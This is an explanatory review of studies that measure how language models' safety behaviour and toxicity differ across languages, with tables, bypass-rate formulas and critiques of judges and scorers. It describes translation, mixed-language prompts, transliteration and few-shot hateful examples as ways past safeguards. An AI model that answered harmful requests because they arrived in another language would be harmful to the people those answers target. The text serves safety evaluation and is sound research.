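| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
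| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The average gap is still only about 0.04, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 0.16. In English, Flash scores slightly higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other three languages, Flash scores 0.10 lower than Pro, so someone who tested only in English would choose the wrong model.

Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret. With this many prompts, sampling error could produce a difference of up to about 0.04 between English and the other three languages, if we treat the prompts as independent. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B have clearly larger gaps, and Kimi K2 is borderline. The two DeepSeek models score about 0.04 higher outside English, which is weak evidence of a reversal.

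The researchers suggest that safety training carries over to other languages less reliably in smaller or less safety-tuned models. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B fit this suggestion, but the score of Qwen3-235B, a large model built to be multilingual, fell almost as much as Llama 3 8B's.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a smaller test, found very little difference between languages in a model's own refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful prompts across nine configurations of English, Spanish and Chinese. Like AIR-BENCH Live, though, it includes no low-resource language.

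### Opposite patterns in open models

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, covers eight open models and up to 60 languages, including some low-resource ones. The researchers translated prompts from the test set of WildGuard, a moderation tool, and measured how often the models answered harmfully. For six of the models in eight languages, the table shows the percentage of harmful answers among those the researchers could score. Apertus is a family of open models from Switzerland.

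| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B | Apertus 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Dutch | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Arabic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Bengali | 0.3 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
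| Albanian | 0.3 | 0.6 | 17.6 | 5.1 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Amharic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

The unsafe rates of Qwen-27B and gpt-oss stay below 1% in all of these languages. Both models' rates are three times as high in Amharic as in English, about the same ratio as the "threefold risk" of 2023. But here that means six extra harmful answers per thousand, so a ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a language gap causes.

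Olmo-32B mostly fits the pattern in the early studies, with an unsafe rate about four times as high in Bengali and Albanian as in English. Its low rate in Amharic may not mean that its safeguards work there, because some models gave so many broken answers in certain languages that the researchers could score only a small, unrepresentative share. Apertus-70B, for example, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts.

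Llama-70B shows close to the opposite pattern. Its rate in English is about ten times its rate in Dutch and more than twice its rate in Amharic. Of these languages, only Chinese has a higher rate than English, and the difference is slight. One possible reason is that some prompts use English phrasing that helps them get past safeguards, and translation weakens this effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same translations made Olmo-32B less safe.

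The two Apertus columns compare Apertus 8B with a newer model of the same size, Apertus 1.5 8B. The newer model's unsafe rate is more than 60% lower in seven of the eight languages, but only 14% lower in Amharic. The original model's unsafe rate has no clear gradient from high-resource to low-resource languages, whereas the newer model is about equally safe in most languages and noticeably worse in Amharic. Better safety training can therefore make a model safer in every language while creating a gap between the lowest-resource languages and the rest.

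### Prompts that were safe in English

The study with the most languages is by Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Some of a model's harmful answers in Hausa, say, are to prompts that it would also have answered harmfully in English. Migone leaves these prompts out and reports a conditional rate:

conditional bypass rate = prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in translation ÷ prompts answered safely in English

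In a made-up example, a model answers 80 of 100 harmful prompts safely in English but answers 22 of those 80 unsafely in Hausa. Its conditional bypass rate is 22 ÷ 80, or 27.5%. The rate excludes the other 20 prompts, however the model answers them in Hausa.

The ten models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. English safeguards clearly failed to carry over for many prompts, but the rates count only answers that change from safe in English to unsafe in another language, not the reverse. A second model could answer 30 of the 100 prompts unsafely in English and only 20 in Hausa, making it safer in Hausa overall. If it answered 15 of those 20 safely in English, its bypass rate would still be 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. Because answers vary between runs, even repeating the test in English could produce some "bypasses".

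A bypass rate of 22% therefore doesn't mean that translation raised the unsafe rate by 22 points. The study's average rates also can't show a gradient from high to low resource level, because every language it tested except English is low-resource.

The rates were highest in certain language families, a pattern that was broadly similar across the models. Welo Data (2026), the company where Migone works, names the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Swahili, and the Nilo-Saharan family of northern and eastern Africa. Migone warns that the ranking of languages is confounded by degenerate translations, which are failed machine translations that, for instance, repeat a word or leave out much of the sentence. If translation software fails more often in Niger-Congo languages, the high rates there may come from broken prompts instead of the models' weakness in those languages. A broken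 prompt might no longer trigger a safeguard, or might lead to an odd answer that the judge mislabels.

All ten models received prompts in the same languages, so broken translations could skew their results in the same direction and produce a shared ordering of languages. Broken translations are less likely to explain why one model does badly in a language where another does well. Migone found that these differences between models were statistically significant and remained after every control. The evidence that models differ in which languages they handle safely is therefore stronger than the evidence that certain language families are inherently risky.

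Even capable translators make enough mistakes to matter. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used recent GPT models to translate 296 harmful requests. An automatic check accepted 96.6% of the translations into Haitian Creole, 91.2% into Swahili, 88.5% into Lao and 74.0% into Igbo. The check found harmful intent in at least 93.6% of the prompts in each language, so most of the rejected translations were still harmful. But a translation can keep the harmful intent and lose the detail that made the original request difficult to refuse or easy to answer.

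Migone also found that the ranking of the models is unstable. Nine of the ten changed rank across three ways of conditioning on English safety, although all three estimate the same quantity from the same responses. An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 95 of 100 prompts safely in English, and model B answers 60 of those 95 safely and no others. In Hausa, A fails on 33 of its 95 prompts, including 12 of the 60 it shares with B, and B fails on 15 of the 60. On each model's own safe prompts, the bypass rate is 35% for A and 25% for B. On the shared prompts, it is 20% for A and still 25% for B, so their order reverses.

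Model A looks worse on the first comparison because it was safer in English. Its safe set includes 35 difficult prompts that B failed in English, so B's rate excludes them. Conditional rates need this kind of check before anyone uses them to choose between models.

Welo Data sells multilingual data for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in findings like these. Welo Data (2025) announced a study of ten models in 79 languages eleven months before the paper came out. If the paper uses the same responses, the models in it date from 2025 or earlier. The paper is more cautious than Welo Data's promotional page of the same title, *Global Security Blind Spots*, which presents translation as a practical way around safeguards and omits the degenerate translations and unstable rankings.

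### Smaller models and smaller samples

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a much smaller test that anyone can repeat on a laptop in about two hours. He translated 100 requests from HarmBench, an established set of harmful prompts, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog with the translation model NLLB. He gave them to Llama-3.1-8B and used a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to label the answers.

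Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright prompts because they tested ability more than safety. For example, the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. On the remaining 75 prompts, it gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages (9.3%). There were eight each in Swahili and Bengali, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and five in Tagalog.

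His statistical test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from five translations of the same 75 prompts. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. In Tagalog, the safest of the five, five prompts had an unsafe answer only in Tagalog, and none had one only in English. If the two languages were equally safe, the chance of all five falling on the Tagalog side would be 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%. For Swahili and Bengali it would be 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%. The difference from English therefore holds up if the labels are right. Among the other five languages, there is no sign that safety varies with the amount of available text, since Hindi and Yoruba tie despite a large difference in it, but 75 prompts could easily miss a modest effect.

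The classifier's labels are the weakest part of the test. Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and this changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points. He had no similar check on the classifier, and he notes that no Yoruba speaker has verified the six unsafe labels behind Yoruba's highest rate.

Gaikwad contrasts his 9.3% with the 79% success rate against GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that two more years of safety training may explain the improvement. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 79% counts success in any of four languages and the tests used different models, prompts and judges. Two years also overstates the gap, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 test.

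Other tests of small models also find a large gap between English and other languages, but the gap does not grow steadily as the amount of text available in a language falls. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more text available than Bengali. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B instead refused too many harmless prompts.

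*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 313 prompts per language. Before any extra training, its unsafe rate was 1.9% in English, 9.9% in Vietnamese, 19.5% in Chinese, 22.0% in Thai, 33.2% in Indonesian, 34.8% in Hebrew, 47.6% in Japanese and 57.2% in Bengali. Bengali was the worst, as it was for ChatGPT in 2023, and Japanese was far worse than its resource level would suggest, as it was in XSafety.

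Human labels give firmer evidence that a gap remains in some commercial models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for harmfulness and comprehension. GPT-4o Mini's unsafe rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's barely changed. The researchers found that where models understood little, their apparent safety came mostly from failing to engage with the request, which was a particular problem in Yoruba.

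### The joint test by government institutes

Vij and colleagues also relied on human labels in the joint exercise by government AI institutes, and found moderate gaps between languages. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but report the results as "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. For both models, every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

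The lag behind English did not follow resource level closely, since Mandarin and Japanese lagged along with Swahili. The English answer alone was acceptable about as often as the Cantonese answer alone. For privacy, English was weaker than other languages, with acceptability about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

Attempts to make the models ignore their instructions produced the worst results. For at least one of the models, acceptability on these prompts was only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The gap between the two models was also larger in some harm categories than the average suggests, reaching 31 points in Swahili.

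Part of the lag may come from language ability, because an acceptable answer has to be relevant as well as safe. The annotators saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages. Annotators' personal judgement explains little of the difference, since more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the models' answers.

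The companies that build the most advanced models also treat the problem as unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, says that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. For risks as severe as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks, even a low rate of unsafe answers in one language could matter, because an attacker can choose which language to use.

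### Why the results differ

Lemofouet and colleagues still describe a consistent rise in vulnerability in low-resource languages, citing recent work that includes IndicJR, which found such a rise across 12 Indian languages. This contrasts with the small gaps in AIR-BENCH Live, partly because the tests covered different languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were tested there only in well-resourced languages, whereas the tests in Yoruba used older or smaller models such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. This makes it hard to separate progress in the models from differences between languages by comparing the headline figures. The results for Qwen-27B and gpt-oss are more informative because they show low rates in Bengali and Amharic as well.

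The same language effect can also look negligible on very easy prompts, large on moderately difficult ones, and small on attacks that nearly always work. Suppose that translation into some language doubles the odds of an unsafe answer, where the odds are the unsafe rate divided by the safe rate. An unsafe rate of 1% in English would then rise to about 2%, 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, and 95% to only 97%.

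Gaikwad's results depend on the type of prompt. Across all five languages, the unsafe rate was 4.4% for plain requests and 19.2% for HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with a passage of background text. A test with only plain requests would have found less than half the overall gap. New prompts can also change the English baseline. With the same judge, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the English prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024 and 0.62 on those of *AIR-BENCH Live*.

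*Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 languages at four resource levels, compares ordinary translation with mixed-language prompts and with transliteration, which writes a language in a different script. Mixed-language prompts remained effective even at the lowest resource level, while vulnerability to transliteration depended on the script. Studies that use only ordinary translation would miss both effects.

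The judges also treat irrelevant answers differently. Gaikwad's classifier has to label them safe or unsafe, the AIR-BENCH Live judge could give them half a point as evasive, and the institutes' annotators could mark them unacceptable. So the choice of judge can widen or narrow the measured gap even when the models' answers are identical.

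## Toxicity prompts and automatic toxicity scorers

Tests in which a model continues a text, rather than answering a request, depend even more on the automatic scorer. Most of the multilingual versions use Perspective API, an online scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that supports only 17 languages. Studies that use it report somewhat more toxic text in languages with less training data, but the differences are small and irregular, and some of them probably come from the scorer.

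### Three measures from the same scores

The method goes back to RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues built in 2020 from English web text. They cut sentences in half and had models complete them. A model that is usually civil may still produce abuse once in twenty attempts, so researchers sample several continuations of each prompt and score them all. They then report one or more of these measures:

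average toxicity = sum of all scores ÷ number of continuations

expected maximum toxicity = sum of each prompt's highest score ÷ number of prompts

toxicity probability = prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more ÷ all prompts

Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The first set scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The average toxicity is 1.8 ÷ 8, or about 0.23. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of each set's highest score, 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.45. Only the first prompt has a continuation above the threshold, so the toxicity probability is 50%.

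The last two measures rise with the number of continuations. If every continuation had a 4% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 34% with 10 continuations per prompt and 64% with 25. Jain and colleagues used 10, while *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) used 25 in one test and 800 in another. Average toxicity doesn't rise in this way, but it can hide rare, highly toxic continuations. A model that always scores 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise.

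Output length also affects toxicity scores, since a longer text has more room for an insult. Jain and colleagues let models write up to 512 tokens (pieces of words), whereas *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) limited them to 20. Toxicity figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the measure has the same name.

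### Web text in 17 languages

Jain and colleagues built PolygloToxicityPrompts from whole documents instead of sentences. They collected more than 100 million documents from two large text collections, mC4 and The Pile, and scored their toxicity with Perspective API. In each language they took 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale, for 25,000 per language and 425,000 in total. They used the first half of each document as the prompt. The average prompt is about 400 tokens long. To save computing time, they ran their tests on 5,000 prompts per language.

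Toxic documents were hard to find in mC4 because its creators had already removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities. In nine languages, including Czech and Dutch, fewer than one document in 10,000 was toxic, so Jain and colleagues added machine translations of toxic texts from other languages. These translations make up 16.8% of the whole benchmark, but all of them are in those nine languages, where they average nearly a third of the prompts. The benchmark is described as "naturally occurring" text, which is less accurate for Czech and Dutch than for Hindi and Russian.

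The toxicity scores of the translations correlated at 0.725 with those of the originals, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign that a small amount of translated text does little harm. But correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift in scores. If every text scored 0.1 higher after translation, the correlation would be perfect.

The next table shows their results for six multilingual models. Aya 101 is the model Üstün and colleagues introduced. The number after each Bloomz model's name is its parameter count.

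| Model | Average toxicity, high-resource | Medium | Low | Toxicity probability, high-resource | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 560M | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 27.2% | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| Bloomz 1.1B | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 34.5% | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Bloomz 3B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 33.1% | 26.8% | 41.6% |
| Bloomz 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 34.2% | 28.9% | 41.6% |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
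| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 26.4% | 28.7% | 27.1% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity decreases as the amount of available text increases. All six models have higher average toxicity at the low level than at the high level, but only three become more toxic both from high to medium and from medium to low. The other three, the larger Bloomz models, are least toxic at the medium level. Toxicity probability rises at both steps only for Aya 101, and it hardly changes for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

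Of the 17 languages, only Indonesian seems to be in class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale, so the "low-resource" columns would describe a single language.

The results for individual languages fit a gradient even less well. The multilingual models had their lowest average toxicity in Russian and Dutch, and all of them wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, yet all four languages are in class 4, the medium level. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models do badly in Hindi because it is scarce in pre-training data and they get little safety training in it. That may well be true, but their classification puts Hindi in the same class as Dutch. Translated prompts don't explain the pattern either, since the Czech and Dutch prompt sets include them and the Hindi and Russian sets don't.

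### Comparing languages with different prompts

Jain and colleagues chose unmatched web texts because they wanted prompts that resemble real text and because translated English prompts can miss what people find insulting in another language. But a Czech prompt may come from a forum quarrel about football and a Dutch one from a crime report, so comparisons between languages have the same weakness as comparisons based on locally written requests.

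Balancing the four toxicity bands reduces this problem. Across all models, the correlation between a prompt's toxicity and its continuation's was 0.49, so the prompt's score accounts for about a quarter of the variation. For base models, which have only been pre-trained, the correlation was 0.65. The bands also apply to whole documents, but each prompt is only the first half of one. If insults tend to come late in Czech pages and early in Dutch ones, the prompts will differ in toxicity even though the documents match.

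The benchmark is more reliable for comparing models in the same language, because they all continue the same texts. One can also compare how much two models' average toxicity differs between the high and low levels. This gap is an increase of 0.040 for Bloomz 7.1B and 0.019 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Anything unusual about the Indonesian pages would affect both models, so the evidence that Bloomz has the larger gap is stronger than the evidence that either gap reflects the language itself. The comparison is still imperfect, because GPT-3.5-Turbo writes much longer continuations than at least the smallest Bloomz model.

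### Model size and training

Jain and colleagues tested 62 models without any separate filters that companies may add to their products. Average toxicity ranged from 0.078 for a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to 0.328 for Pythia 6.9B, a base model.

Pythia is useful for testing the effect of size because its developers trained every version on the same data. Its toxicity on the English prompts rose with size and levelled off at about 2.8 billion parameters. Across base models from different families, size and toxicity were almost uncorrelated (0.015). Safety-trained models showed no consistent trend either. Toxicity fell and then rose as the chat versions of Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it rose and then fell in another family, Tulu 2, but the differences were small in both.

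Post-training had a clearer effect. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281. Models trained to follow instructions and models trained on preferences between answers both scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Four methods of preference training gave almost the same results when used on the same data.

Jain and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemma 7B, one trained on people's preferences and the other on preferences from AI models, both in English only. The version trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English, but the one trained on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages, which an English test would miss. The researchers warn that AI models' toxicity ratings may be closer to Perspective API's than people's ratings are, so the English result may partly reflect that similarity.

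### Scorer bias in translated prompts

Üstün and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched topics by using the same sentences in every language. They took 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts sentences with non-toxic openings, translated them with the model NLLB and cut the translations in half. They then measured how often Aya 101 continued these openings with toxic text. Across 14 languages, the expected maximum toxicity averaged 0.22, and the toxicity probability averaged 8%.

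A second version of Aya, with extra safety training, scored no better, at 0.24 and 8%. But human experts found that the same training cut harmful answers to malicious requests by 78% to 89%. Safety training can therefore teach a model to refuse such requests in many languages without making its continuations of a text less toxic.

The translated openings scored as more toxic in some languages than in others, even before a model had continued them. Machine translation may have made some of them ruder, since translation systems sometimes add abuse that the original lacks. The scorer may also give the same meaning a higher toxicity score in certain languages. Üstün and colleagues removed the openings that scored as toxic after translation, which deals with the worst cases. But this filter relies on the same scorer and removes different sentences in each language, so the sets of openings no longer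 match exactly across languages.

The results for German and Portuguese suggest a bias in the scorer. All the models that Üstün and colleagues tested had a much higher toxicity probability in these two languages than in the other twelve, though neither language is short of training data. The researchers caution that Perspective API may be biased, citing a study by Nogara and colleagues (2023) in which it rated German content as significantly more toxic than comparable English and Italian content. Jain and colleagues report that Perspective API uses one large multilingual model for most languages but separate, smaller models for German and Portuguese, which makes this explanation more likely.

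A bias of this kind can create a gradient or hide one. Suppose the correct average score for a model's continuations is 0.20 in both German and Indonesian. If the scorer adds 0.05 in Indonesian, the model appears to have a gradient that doesn't exist. Now suppose the correct averages are 0.15 in German and 0.25 in Indonesian. If the scorer adds 0.10 in German, both languages score 0.25 and the real gradient disappears from the results. The known bias against German would hide a gradient in this way, because German is a high-resource language.

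Toxicity probability can exaggerate the scorer's error because it depends on a threshold. If the highest-scoring continuation of every prompt should score 0.45 and the scorer adds 0.10, the expected maximum toxicity rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but the toxicity probability rises from 0% to 100%. Real scores are more spread out, so the jump would be smaller, but a small bias can still push many continuations over the threshold.

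PolygloToxicityPrompts used Perspective API both to help choose the prompts and to score the continuations, so a bias in the scorer affects the results in two ways. If Perspective API overrates the toxicity of German text, a German document in the most toxic band is really milder than an English document in the same band. The model then probably writes a milder continuation, which the scorer also overrates. The two errors partly cancel out, but measuring by how much would require human ratings. Jain and colleagues did not collect any because of the number of texts and because people often disagree about what is toxic.

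Scores can also change because Jigsaw retrains the service without publishing the model behind it. Jain and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore all the texts instead of copying figures from an older paper.

### RTP-LX and training in English only

RTP-LX, a benchmark by Adrian de Wynter and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It has about 1,000 prompts in each of 28 languages. Professional translators adapted some from RealToxicityPrompts, and people wrote others to draw out abuse specific to one culture. Human translation and writing carry less risk of clumsy or accidentally toxic prompts than the machine translation behind Aya's test. Jain and colleagues found that their own prompts led the same models to produce more toxic text than the RTP-LX prompts did, which they attribute to their prompts being longer.

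Li and colleagues used RTP-LX to test whether training in English reduces toxicity in other languages. They trained six open models to prefer non-toxic continuations over toxic ones, using 24,576 English prompts with one continuation of each kind. They compared each model's toxicity in the 17 languages that Perspective API supports, before and after the training.

| Model | Average toxicity before | After | Expected maximum before | After | Toxicity probability before | After |
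|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.502 | 0.157 | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.493 | 0.185 | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.139 | 0.054 | 0.517 | 0.269 | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.142 | 0.061 | 0.557 | 0.314 | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 0.063 | 0.613 | 0.298 | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 0.150 | 0.062 | 0.559 | 0.303 | 56.8% | 23.2% |

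Every model became much less toxic on all three measures. Scorer bias is a smaller concern here than in a comparison between languages, because the same scorer rated both versions of each model on the same prompts. The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of these models' parameters to save computing power.

Since training on refusals usually carries over poorly to other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. Each layer of a language model contains many small units called neurons. A neuron compares the model's current activations with a stored pattern, its key vector. If they match, the neuron adds a second stored pattern, its value vector, to the activations, and this makes certain words more likely. The contribution of all the neurons in a layer is

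layer output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v* is a neuron's value vector and *a* is how strongly the neuron responds. Li and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors favour toxic words in several languages at once. Toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons. The English training lowered their activity, so the model became less likely to write toxic words in the other languages too.

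The effect still varied by language, and in mGPT toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The researchers found that the training carried over better to languages whose sentences the model represents much like their English translations. They measured this similarity by how reliably they could use the model's activations to match a sentence with its translation. Languages with less pre-training text may match English less closely, so the training could work less well for them, although none of the 17 languages is low-resource by the standards of most other benchmarks.

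The training also made every model's continuations less fluent, as measured by the probability another model assigned to the text, and made the larger models' continuations more repetitive. But BLOOM 7.1B scored almost as well as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

### Refusal training tested on toxicity prompts

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used toxicity prompts to test refusals, and judged the answers with safety classifiers instead of a toxicity scorer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it from which someone else had removed the ability to refuse. They trained this second version to refuse harmful requests again, using four mixes of 12 European languages. Their low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, so "low"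 is again relative. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | RTP-LX, high-resource | RTP-LX, low-resource | PolygloToxicityPrompts, high-resource | PolygloToxicityPrompts, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.76 | 8.82 | 5.93 | 11.50 |
| Refusals removed | 20.55 | 15.69 | 19.35 | 19.31 |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 2.30 | 2.16 | 3.44 | 1.85 |
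| Retrained in six high-resource languages | 2.61 | 0.53 | 2.82 | 1.46 |
| Retrained in English only | 1.56 | 0.42 | 3.34 | 2.11 |
| Retrained in all languages except English | 1.68 | 1.46 | 3.73 | 2.17 |

(The paper's text gives 0.99% as the low-resource result on RTP-LX after English-only training, but that is the average for all 12 languages.)

The original chat model was two to three times as likely to give a harmful answer in the low-resource languages. When its refusals were removed, the gap disappeared on one benchmark and reversed on the other. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2, where the gap was small before safety training and grew afterwards. The original model's gap seems to come from weaker safeguards in some languages, not from a greater tendency to write harmful text in them.

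After retraining, all four versions had slightly lower rates in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, even when the training data was only in English. But the models had also become worse at ordinary tasks. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave them harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model rate the answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the original chat model averaged 2.67 and the model retrained only in English averaged 1.14. In the high-resource languages, they averaged 3.93 and 3.95.

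The model retrained in English also often answered in the wrong language. On the researchers' own set of harmful requests, only about half of its answers in the low-resource languages were in the language of the request, and in Slovak only 23% were. A low rate of harmful answers is much less impressive if the model is also of little use to Slovak speakers. The results for PolygloToxicityPrompts are weaker evidence because that benchmark covers only two of the six low-resource languages, Polish and Czech.

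### Hateful text in Singapore's languages

In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini as the judge because Perspective API does not support Malay or Tamil. They built their benchmark, SGToxicGuard, from existing sets of hateful sentences and tested six models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's English-based vernacular. In one task, the model replies to a hateful remark. In another, it has to turn a hateful message into an engaging social media post, which is closer to a harmful request than to a continuation test.

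Most models did well in the first task. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave hateful replies in fewer than 0.4% of cases in every language. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, which gave hateful replies in 9.7% of cases in Malay and 7.9% in Tamil, and SeaLLM, which did so in 14.6% of cases in Tamil. The second task was much harder, as the percentages of hateful posts show.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
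|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

All six models wrote the fewest hateful posts in English, usually by a wide margin. Hu and colleagues report a strong link between low-resource languages and hateful output, but the link is weak among the other four languages. Hateful output averaged 35% in Malay, 36% in Chinese, 43% in Singlish and 45% in Tamil, so Chinese was no safer than Malay despite having far more training text. Llama 3.1 did worst in Chinese. Even SEA-LION and SeaLLM, which were built for Southeast Asia, were less safe in Malay and Tamil than in English.

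Qwen wrote a hateful post in 0.1% of the English cases and 36.3% of the Singlish ones. Singlish shares most of its vocabulary with English, so the model can presumably understand most of a Singlish sentence, and a failure to understand the request is unlikely to explain the gap. Safeguards that depend on the style of standard English would explain it better. However, the two sets aren't exact translations of each other, because the languages other than English have their own local version of the source material.

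When Hu and colleagues put two examples of hateful replies before the conversation, some models became far worse. SEA-LION's rate rose from 0.3% to 8.8% in English, from 0.9% to 61.5% in Chinese and from 0.1% to 58.4% in Tamil. They later tried one, three and five examples as well, and the results were erratic. When asked to write posts in Malay, Llama 3.1 had rates of 69.6%, 1.2%, 60.3%, 0.6% and 1.1% with zero, one, two, three and five examples. Safeguards are unlikely to switch on and off like this. More plausibly, the format of the prompt sometimes made the model produce something other than a post, so the tests with examples reveal little about differences between languages.

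A third task has a similar problem. The model had to fill a blank in a hateful sentence by choosing a social group or the answer "I am not sure". Mistral chose a group in 18% of the English cases and in over 90% in each of the other languages. But it never chose "I am not sure" in English. The remaining 82% of its English answers were "invalid", which Hu and colleagues counted as neutral. Some of these may be refusals and others unusable text, and without separate figures it isn't clear how much safer Mistral is in English.

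### How reliable judges are in each language

Hu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against human judgments. It agreed with people on 93.25% of 400 sampled items. On sentences that people had already labelled as hateful or not, its accuracy was 98.7% in English, 98.5% in Chinese, 96.3% in Singlish, 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil. Its error rate was about five times as high in Tamil as in English.

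The effect of such errors depends on how often the tested model fails. A judge's hit rate is the share of hateful texts that it labels hateful, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels hateful. The measured rate is then

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in English, but 95% and 5% in another language. If a model's true rate is 2% in both languages, the measured rate will be 3.0% in English and 6.8% in the other language, so the model will look more than twice as dangerous outside English. If the true rate is 40% in both, the measured rates will be 40.2% and 41.0%. Errors of this size could account for the whole gap between languages for a recent model that rarely fails, but not for the gaps of 20 points or more in the hateful posts above.

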